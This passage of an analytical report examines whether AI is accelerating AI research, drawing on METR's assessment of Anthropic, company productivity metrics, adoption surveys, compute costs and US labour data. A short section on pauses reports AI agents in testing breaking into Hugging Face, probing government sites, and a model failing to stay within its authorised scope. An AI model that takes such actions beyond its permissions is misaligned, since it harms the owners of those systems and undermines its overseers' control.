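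A doubling looked unlikely because some of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not speed up. If half of the earlier progress came from compute and half from better methods, the contribution from methods would have to triple for the total to double. If METR's figure is right and the split was anything like this, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers improve their methods has risen by considerably more than the headline number.

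### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, and METR attaches substantial uncertainty to it. At 80%, if a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, AI accounts for eight of the extra ten, and the company would gain 12 without it. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI accounts for about 2.4 extra points, and if it has tripled, for 16.

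METR thinks that factors besides AI contributed a good deal to the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI's share grew over the following year. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed about how much to credit to AI. People inside the company can see everything METR saw and more, so their disagreement suggests that full publication would not have settled the question.

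AI mostly contributes as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This gain is limited, because the ideas people used to skip were presumably the ones they thought less promising.

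### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of their own, which track quite different things.

| Measure | Definition | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code at Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Code that a typical engineer merges per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 |
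| Research that Claude "leads" | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February |
| Staff uplift at Anthropic | Employees' own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | About 4 times in spring 2026, about 12 times in October |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, by OpenAI's own measurements |

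**Code** is the easiest of these to count. The timing of the eightfold rise in code per engineer is more informative than its size, which Anthropic thinks overstates the gain in productivity. Code per engineer stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer.

An eightfold increase in code could still be large after heavy discounting. METR argued in a 2026 note that the increase makes an uplift of more than twofold plausible for Anthropic's researchers. As a simple illustration, if code makes up a third of what a researcher needs to produce a result, and more code can partly replace the rest, then eight times the code doubles the output. This follows from the standard formula, since the cube root of eight is two.

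Anthropic also tests its models on coding. On the hardest and least specified tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The first result is more interesting for research because it suggests that progress isn't confined to problems that are easy to score. But nobody outside the company has audited either result, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

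Anthropic published the 26% figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, where it notes that its own models did the rating. The figure is a share of work and gives little indication of how important that work is. It is compatible with METR's finding that AI makes no highly significant contributions alone if the work Claude leads is mostly less critical.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches about 50% in February 2027 and 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two figures passes 90% by February 2027. Both projections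 would be wrong if the last tasks are much harder to hand over than the first, as is usually the case in automation.

The name OpenAI's announcement gives to this category of worker suggests more independence than its definition does. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam applies a stricter standard to the same systems, and concludes from OpenAI's data that they work reliably without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A worker who can do three days' work with regular check-ins is useful, and quite like a human intern, but can't run a project.

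### From twelvefold to twofold

Staff estimates of their speed-up are far higher than METR's estimate for the company. Staff working with Mythos Preview gave the fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used in their threshold calculation. By October, employees with the best internal model estimated a speed-up of about 12 times, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. They gave these answers by clicking on emoji in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service.

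METR has long been sceptical of such numbers. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading of the fourfold claim, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without AI. It concludes that this is very unlikely. People who answer a quick poll are probably thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most.

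Even if the answers were correct, the company would speed up by much less, because experiments also need chips, and AI doesn't make a training run finish twelve times sooner. On the estimate mentioned earlier, salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing models and computing for most of the rest. The table shows how much total research effort rises if staff become more productive and computing power stays the same. The first result column assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between staff and computing power, and the second assumes 0.5.

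| Gain in staff productivity | Research effort, elasticity of 1 | Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1.5 times |

So a twelvefold gain for individual staff and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. With an elasticity of 1, the first roughly implies the second. This match shouldn't be taken as confirmation, because staff probably overstate their gains and more research effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress. The second column is more useful. If staff and computing power are as poor substitutes as it assumes, no speed-up of the staff could double the pace of research, so the doubling must have required more computing power for experiments, more people or AI that improves the choice of experiments.

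The biggest difference between the two kinds of speed may come from the choice of experiments. Brinsa points out that ten quick experiments can all produce nothing worth keeping. The researcher who runs them will still feel ten times as fast, but the model improves only when someone tries the right thing.

### Is the loop sustaining itself?

Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Both could be true even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. For example, growth in staff and chips alone might produce ten points of progress a year. If the loop strength is 0.5, the better AI resulting from those ten points produces another five, those five produce 2.5 more, and so on, so the yearly pace settles at 20 points. In general, the long-run pace is the pace that outside inputs alone would produce, divided by one minus the loop strength.

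| Loop strength | Long-run pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate) | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A doubling is therefore about what a loop halfway to the threshold would produce, as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. If it stopped adding them, progress would slow again. The calculation assumes no feedback before October 2025. If the loop already had a strength of 0.2 then, it would need to have reached 0.6 to produce a doubling.

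This is slightly at odds with Naam's estimate that the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, feedback would raise the long-run pace of progress by at most a quarter, which is just below the bottom of METR's range. He could reply that the present speed-up is temporary, like the one-time jump in the apple-picking model. A loop stronger than one would also double the pace at some point as progress accelerated. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

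Growth in inputs makes AI's contribution even harder to isolate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in staff, experiments or the chips that run AI agents. The use of chips to run agents can grow quickly: OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. When a company runs many more copies of its models, the extra progress counts as "due to AI", although part of it comes from giving AI more chips. For self-sustaining acceleration, the gain has to come from AI becoming better or cheaper to run.

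Reallocation on that scale also can't continue for long, because a share that has already passed 1% cannot rise 100-fold again without exceeding 100%. Once reallocation runs out, the number of AI researchers can grow only as fast as the company's stock of chips and the efficiency of its models allow. OpenAI's recent gains should start to fade within a year or two if they owe much to reallocation and nothing else takes over, but not if they owe more to better models.

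The evidence on bottlenecks, by contrast, suggests further acceleration. METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed progress up further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project as it received more detail, and it says it isn't confident in its current one. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding from the public version, which is a pity because the question of self-sustaining acceleration depends on this finding more than any other.

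thezvi reads the report as support for something close to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, on what the newsletter itself calls a naive extrapolation. That goes well beyond METR's evidence, which concerns people working faster with AI on tasks that are easy to check. It isn't absurd, though. The same people who found the doubling surprising were relying on arguments about diminishing returns that would also have counted against the next one.

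### Brakes by choice

Companies can also choose to slow the loop, as they did several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

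These pauses were short and partial. Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4 between August and October, the same months in which it paused part of its training and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In June the company had said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Short pauses could still add up if they became routine. In Burtsev's model, if safety checks lengthened each cycle from four months to six and the reproduction number stayed at the 1.5 used earlier, the maximum factor by which an advantage can multiply in a year would fall by a third.

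When a laboratory holds back a finished model, its own researchers can still use it, so the research loop can continue while customers wait. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

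## Data on adoption: has use accelerated with capability?

Even after a laboratory releases a model, customers can be slow to use it. Citadel Securities wrote in its reply to the Citrini memo that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". AI may speed up its own development while hospitals and insurers change their routines no faster than they did for earlier computers. In February 2026, the firm argued that earlier technologies had spread along an S-curve and that the share of Americans who used generative AI at work every day was "unexpectedly stable".

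Newer data only partly support the claim. American firms have adopted AI faster since spring 2026, and spending on AI has grown many times faster than the number of users. Firms' output has changed much less.

### The S-curve with numbers

An S-curve starts slowly because few people have experience of the technology to pass on, and it flattens because few non-users remain. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

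*s* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *s* is the share of firms that use the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling on that share, *m* is the time when the share reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets how fast the share rises. If the ceiling is 100%, the number of users per 100 non-users grows by the same percentage every year.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of American employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that collects the results. The number of users per 100 non-users therefore rose from 21 to 28, a growth rate of about 52% a year. If that rate continued, the number would reach 42 after one year, 64 after two and 97 after three,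 and half of all firms would use AI by about August 2029.

This is only an illustration, because small changes in the inputs move the date a long way.

| Census figures used | Assumed ceiling | Share of firms in October 2027 | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to late July 2026 | 100% | 31% | August 2029 |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 100% | 35% | December 2028 |
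| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 50% | 33% | never |

Adding ten more weeks of data makes the date eight months earlier. The second and third rows fit the same two survey results equally well and differ by only two points a year later. The survey result fell by 1.4 points in two weeks last winter, so even another year of data might not be enough to identify the ceiling.

The formula also assumes a constant *r*, but the actual rate has risen. The share of firms using AI grew by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Some of that speed-up is normal on the lower half of an S-curve, but a curve fitted to the first 22 weeks would have reached only 22.8% by early October, when the actual share was 24.6%.

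Firms' use of AI also slightly exceeded their own late-2025 forecast. According to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected then to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In surveys from December to early May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

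Adoption accelerated in 2026, though from a low base. The timing fits the arrival of better AI agents, but one year of survey results can't show what caused the acceleration.

### What counts as using AI

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Most of that increase is probably due to the change in wording.

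Willison, a software developer and blogger, revisited a chart published by the investment firm Apollo in September 2025 that appeared to show AI use by large firms falling. A year later, under the new survey question, 40.7% of large firms used AI. The apparent dip was not the top of the S-curve.

The survey's wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey to use the new name, the share of firms using AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name confused respondents. But the fall is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the share using AI rose from 27% to 28% among firms that gave a definite answer, and the next survey put the overall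 share at 25.0%.

The Census figure also counts all firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but these firms employed 32% of workers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same months and found that 69% of firms used AI. Three quarters of the executives expected their firms to use it within three years.

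The survey of executives puts adoption near the top of its S-curve, but the Census survey puts it at the start of the steep part. Both could be accurate. An executive may answer yes because someone in the marketing department uses a chatbot, while a small employer who last used one a month ago would correctly answer no to the Census question, which asks about the past two weeks.

AI use among small firms also seems wide but shallow. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme, and 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024. But only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most. In the Census data, only 21% to 28% of firms with fewer than 100 employees use AI.

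### What workers do with it

Surveys of workers give higher figures, because employees can use a chatbot whether or not their firm has a policy on it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a table on the St. Louis Fed's data service FRED, gives quarterly results from the Real-Time Population Survey. The share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Since early 2025 the share has risen by 1.8 to 3.4 points every quarter, and the latest gain is the smallest, so growth has been steady with no sign of acceleration.

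Other polls disagree on whether AI use at work is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks several surveys. Use at work is still rising towards 50% in two of them and has fallen in another, by Hartley and colleagues.

Daily use matters more for jobs than occasional use, and Citadel's evidence on it is out of date. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which uses the same survey as Citadel, reported that 10% of workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. The polling company Gallup asks about AI in general, so its results can't be combined with that survey's into a single trend. In Gallup's polls, daily use rose from 8% of workers in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% in the third (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) and 15% by the second quarter of 2026 (Semafor,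 *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026), nearly doubling in a year.

Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey also report how many hours they spend using AI and how much time it saves them. The last two rows of this table are based on their answers, as published in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
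| Workers who used generative AI in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Hours of use per weekly user, in a 40-hour week | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Minutes saved per hour of use | 23 | 21 |

The last row is surprising because each hour of AI use saved slightly less time than before, even though models improved enormously over these two years. People may have started to use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which saves no time, and those who adopted it later may have jobs that suit it less well. The figures are also people's own estimates, which METR's first trial showed to be unreliable. Still, time saved per hour of use should have risen if capability translated directly into use, and nearly all of the growth in saved time came from more people using AI.

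### Spending multiplies while users creep up

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

Part of the rise in these rates comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up. But in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold, which no mix of the older rates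 could produce. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was too little computing power to serve such demand.

Later figures come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion. Other reports six weeks earlier had put it at just over $40 billion, so the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing. Together, the two companies' revenue would be between 0.3% and 0.4% of American output, even if every customer were American.

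The next table converts the main measures to growth per year.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 1.2 times |
| Share of work hours in which people use it | 1.3 times |
| US firms that use AI (Census) | 1.5 times |
| Large companies that are scaling up AI agents (McKinsey) | 1.5 times |
| Workers who use AI daily (Gallup) | 1.9 times |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7 times |

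The fourth row comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

The number of AI users and the amount they spend can grow at very different rates because a few heavy users account for most of the spending. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 20 use AI. Sixteen of them pay $50 a month each for chatbots, and four pay $5,000 a month each for agents that write software or answer customers, for a total of $20,800 a month. A year later, five more firms pay for chatbots, and the four heavy users spend six times as much. Total spending has risen nearly sixfold, to about $121,000 a month, while the number of users has grown by a quarter.

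Real spending seems to follow this pattern. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of the small businesses that use AI pay nothing or less than $100 a month for it, and only 18% use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). An agent that works for hours also uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. Revenue also includes subscriptions from consumers and from abroad, which surveys of American firms don't cover.

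Adoption may be easier to understand as several S-curves, one for each depth of use. Trying a chatbot is near the middle of its curve, while handing whole jobs to agents is near the start. Citadel's question about jobs concerns the use of agents. The Census share therefore understates how quickly pressure on office work might build, but revenue is an imperfect guide too, because some of the money replaces other spending. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their companies had decided against buying a software product because they could build it with coding agents. This is the first step in Citrini's chain of events, and it has happened roughly on schedule. The survey does not show whether software suppliers have had to cut their prices as a result.

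### Could expensive compute protect jobs?

Citadel Securities also argues that the price of computing power will limit adoption. Replacing office workers would take "orders of magnitude" more computing power than people use today. The extra demand would raise its price, and firms would stop replacing people once computing power cost more than a worker's time.

The logic is sound, but Todd's figures suggest that point is far away. In the spring of 2026, he put the rent for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $2 an hour and estimated that it could run ten AI workers of the quality of GPT-5, which works out at about 20 cents per worker per hour. He also gives the example of a coding task that an AI agent does for about $0.30 and a person does in an hour for $30. On those figures, compute would have to become 100 times as expensive before the person was cheaper.

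But AI often fails, and somebody has to check its work. The table assumes that half of all attempts fail, so each success takes two tries on average, and that a person paid $30 an hour checks every attempt.

| Time to check each attempt | Compute per success | Checking per success | Total | Rise in compute price at which the person is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and every attempt succeeds | $0.30 | $0 | $0.30 | 100-fold |
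| 15 minutes | $0.60 | $15 | $15.60 | 25-fold |
| 25 minutes | $0.60 | $25 | $25.60 | 8-fold |
| 30 minutes | $0.60 | $30 | $30.60 | already cheaper |

For a task like this, whether firms replace people depends on the cost of checking, and the price of compute hardly matters. Compute matters more for long jobs with many expensive attempts. Redwood Research estimates that, for the longest tasks models can do, compute costs about 3% as much as a person. Its price could therefore rise about 33-fold before the two cost the same, or about half that if every other attempt fails.

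Compute had become more expensive just before Todd wrote. Rental prices had long fallen by around 30% a year, as each generation of chips delivered more computing power for the money, but then rose by 30% in four months. At that pace, prices would more than double every year, rising eightfold in about two and a half years and a hundredfold in almost six. The cost of a given task would rise more slowly than chip prices, because better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. If that compute fell to a third every year, as it has for training a model to a fixed level of performance, the task would keep getting cheaper even with chip prices doubling. Savings in training don't carry over fully to running a model, but developers have strong reasons to seek savings in both.

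Companies' bills can still rise, because they use the savings to run longer tasks and more attempts. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it, so the constraint Citadel describes already exists for some firms. It probably affects low-value uses first, and most respondents still planned to spend more.

Citadel's claim of "orders of magnitude" also looks too strong. Todd estimates that all the computing power in the world could run the equivalent of 100 million workers of GPT-5's ability, about the number of Americans in cognitive occupations. Such estimates are very rough. Trammell and Korinek's figure is 10 million virtual researchers, though it is for a different kind of worker and only Nvidia's chips. Much of this capacity is also used for training, experiments and consumers' questions. Replacing most office work worldwide would take several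 times more chips than exist. But if capacity keeps doubling every ten months, even a tenfold shortfall would last only about three years.

Todd's forecast for a true human-level AI worker involves a mechanism similar to Citadel's, but he reaches a different conclusion. He thinks competition for chips could push their price towards typical office wages, about $50 an hour. If one chip could run ten AI workers, each would then cost $5 an hour, a tenth of the wage. Jobs would be at less risk than at today's chip prices, but still at risk, and chip owners would collect much of the gain.

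The supply of **power** could slow things down more than its price. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 14 cents an hour, or 7% of the chip's rent, so even doubling electricity prices would change little. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place, because chips in a data centre with no grid connection add nothing. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could supply about 700,000 such chips, or seven million AI workers on Todd's figures.

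Citadel counted about 2,800 planned data centres in the United States. These plans are weak evidence of future supply, because developers can cancel projects that fail to get power, planning permission or finance. But if total capacity were set to grow 2.3-fold in the next year and developers cancelled a quarter of the capacity due to open, the total would still almost double. Cancellations on that scale would delay adoption by a few months. Growth would stop only if developers cancelled nearly everything under construction.

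A simple count of cancelled projects also mixes cancellations that have opposite effects on the price of compute. If a project fails for lack of power, compute becomes scarcer and more expensive, and Citadel's limit comes closer. If it fails because the developer doubts there will be enough customers, the cancellation is a sign of weak adoption, and compute gets cheaper.

### From use to output

Spending on AI shows that customers expect something from it. AI's effect on their output is easiest to study in software, where heavy use began. He et al. found that among 802 developers, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) was 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large increase in activity, but not necessarily in output, because a pull request can be a new feature or a corrected comma.

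Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how a 180% increase in coding speed can lead to only 30% more releases. Suppose writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours become 13 and the release takes 77 hours, which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, there would be only 56% more releases. The 36% share is inferred from the two results, assuming nothing else changed, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure it this way. It agrees with other evidence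 that the steps around the code, especially human review, limit how quickly software is released.

The lack of a matching rise in downloads points to a different limit, users' time and attention. People don't want a third more apps just because a third more are available. Some of the new software may be useful to a few people, or only to its developer, and download counts don't measure that benefit. But a release that nobody uses does almost nothing to turn better AI into higher output.

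Outside software, most executives have noticed little effect from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or on its productivity, defined as sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before adoption sped up, but McKinsey's survey, published in August 2026, suggests that little had changed by then. In that survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year before, and only about 6% qualified as "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of profit to AI. Yet 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive.

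Employees may not turn all the time they save into output, and competition can hide a real productivity gain. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply and they all cut their premiums, customers benefit, but no insurer's profit rises. Sales per employee may not rise either, because each firm sells the same policies for less money. Flat profits are therefore weaker evidence against a productivity gain than they first appear, and so are the executives' answers.

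The gain so far may be too small to see in the data. Workers say that generative AI saves 2.2% of all working hours. If they spent all of that time on equally useful work, and labour accounts for 60% of costs, output would be about 1.3% higher than without AI. Most of that gain had come by late 2024. The increase since then is about 0.4% of output over nearly two years, or 0.2% a year. An executive would struggle to find that in sales figures that move by several per cent for other reasons, and it would barely show in national productivity statistics, which can swing by a percentage point from one year to the next.

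## Labour market data

AI could affect employment statistics sooner than productivity figures, because a firm can stop hiring for some jobs long before its output rises. By late 2026, American figures showed no general loss of jobs to AI and no shortage of demand. Fewer young people held office jobs that AI can partly do, but economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

### What each story predicts

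A demand spiral, a reallocation of workers to other jobs and a slow spread of AI would each look different in the statistics.

| | Demand spiral | Reallocation | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in occupations exposed to AI | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Jobs elsewhere | Fall as sales weaken | Rise | Little change |
| Total labour income after inflation | Falls | Holds up or rises | Little change |
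| Consumer spending | Weak | Holds up | Little change |
| Unemployment | Keeps rising | Rises for a while if workers move slowly | Little change |

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Fewer jobs in exposed occupations and a falling labour share would each be equally consistent with a spiral and a reallocation, so telling the two apart depends on the other rows.

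### Unemployment, spending and pay

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The fall is less reassuring than it looks because the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people over the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), and by these figures the number of people in work barely changed. But if all of those people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would be about 4.6%, close to its level a year earlier, so the smaller labour force can't be masking much unemployment caused by AI.

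US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while economists had expected them to add 90,000. They had added an average of 70,000 a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Much of the drop in job growth since 2024 reflects a smaller supply of workers. Because of retirements and the immigration crackdown, the economy now needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with its working-age population, down from more than 150,000 in 2024.

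Demand was strong. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), and The Straits Times reports that strong consumer spending and AI investment limited job cuts. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years. There were 7.74 million job openings in October, about 40% more than the 5.5 million in Citrini Research's scenario for that month. The Federal Reserve was preparing to raise interest rates because inflation was too high, whereas a central bank facing a slump in demand would normally cut them. Supply problems can also cause high inflation, but spending and output were growing as well.

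The figures on labour income are less clear, because two measures of pay give different results. Average hourly earnings rose by 3% in the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years, and the number of jobs rose by about 0.5%, so total wages grew by about 3.5%. Consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), which would mean that total wages fell slightly in real terms. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that a broader official measure of pay, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose by 1% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. If hours grew as fast as jobs, real labour income rose by about 1.5% on that measure.

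Neither result is the sustained fall that a spiral would require. The gap between them may come partly from bonuses and company shares, which go mostly to high earners, and partly from the different months they cover. But ordinary wages are so close to stagnant that spending now depends more than usual on well-paid workers and owners of capital.

Labour's share of output in the business sector fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, productivity rose by 2.1% and real hourly pay by 1%. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that difference alone would have lowered the labour share by about 0.6 percentage points. AI that replaces workers would also lower the labour share, but the share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so the latest fall is little evidence that AI is the cause.

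Productivity growth has not broken from its recent trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) covers the year in which AI agents began to spread, and growth that year was slightly below the average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. That average is higher than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, but AI agents can't be credited with the improvement because they arrived late in the later period. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but quarterly rates are too erratic to read much into that. For example, the Bureau had just revised the second quarter's rate from 1.4% to 2.1%.

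### Hiring elsewhere

Some of the industry figures look like jobs shifting between sectors. Financial firms employed 129,000 fewer people in November 2026 than at their peak in May 2025, while manufacturers had added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). The Los Angeles Times attributes some of the blue-collar hiring to the AI investment boom. Health care added about 360,000 jobs over the previous year, nearly three times the loss in finance.

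This roughly matches Korinek and colleagues' model, in which office jobs shrink and other work grows. But health care grows as the population ages, whatever happens to AI, and high interest rates can also reduce employment in finance. Professional and business services, which employ many workers exposed to AI, gained jobs in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), although election spending may have helped.

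Job postings for all occupations on the website Indeed were 7.9% higher in November than a year earlier, the first such rise in more than four years. In February, Citadel Securities cited an 11% rise in postings for software engineers, which is also evidence against a collapse.

People who lose jobs are struggling to find new ones. Among the unemployed, 28% had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which Infokava, citing Indeed's research unit, calls the highest share outside a recession since 1950. That fits the slow job search in Korinek and colleagues' model, but a general reluctance to hire would have the same effect, and employers in 2026 were hiring and firing few people.

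### The missing young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of pay records from the payroll company ADP. It covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists rank occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and divide them into five groups.

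They then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the others. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

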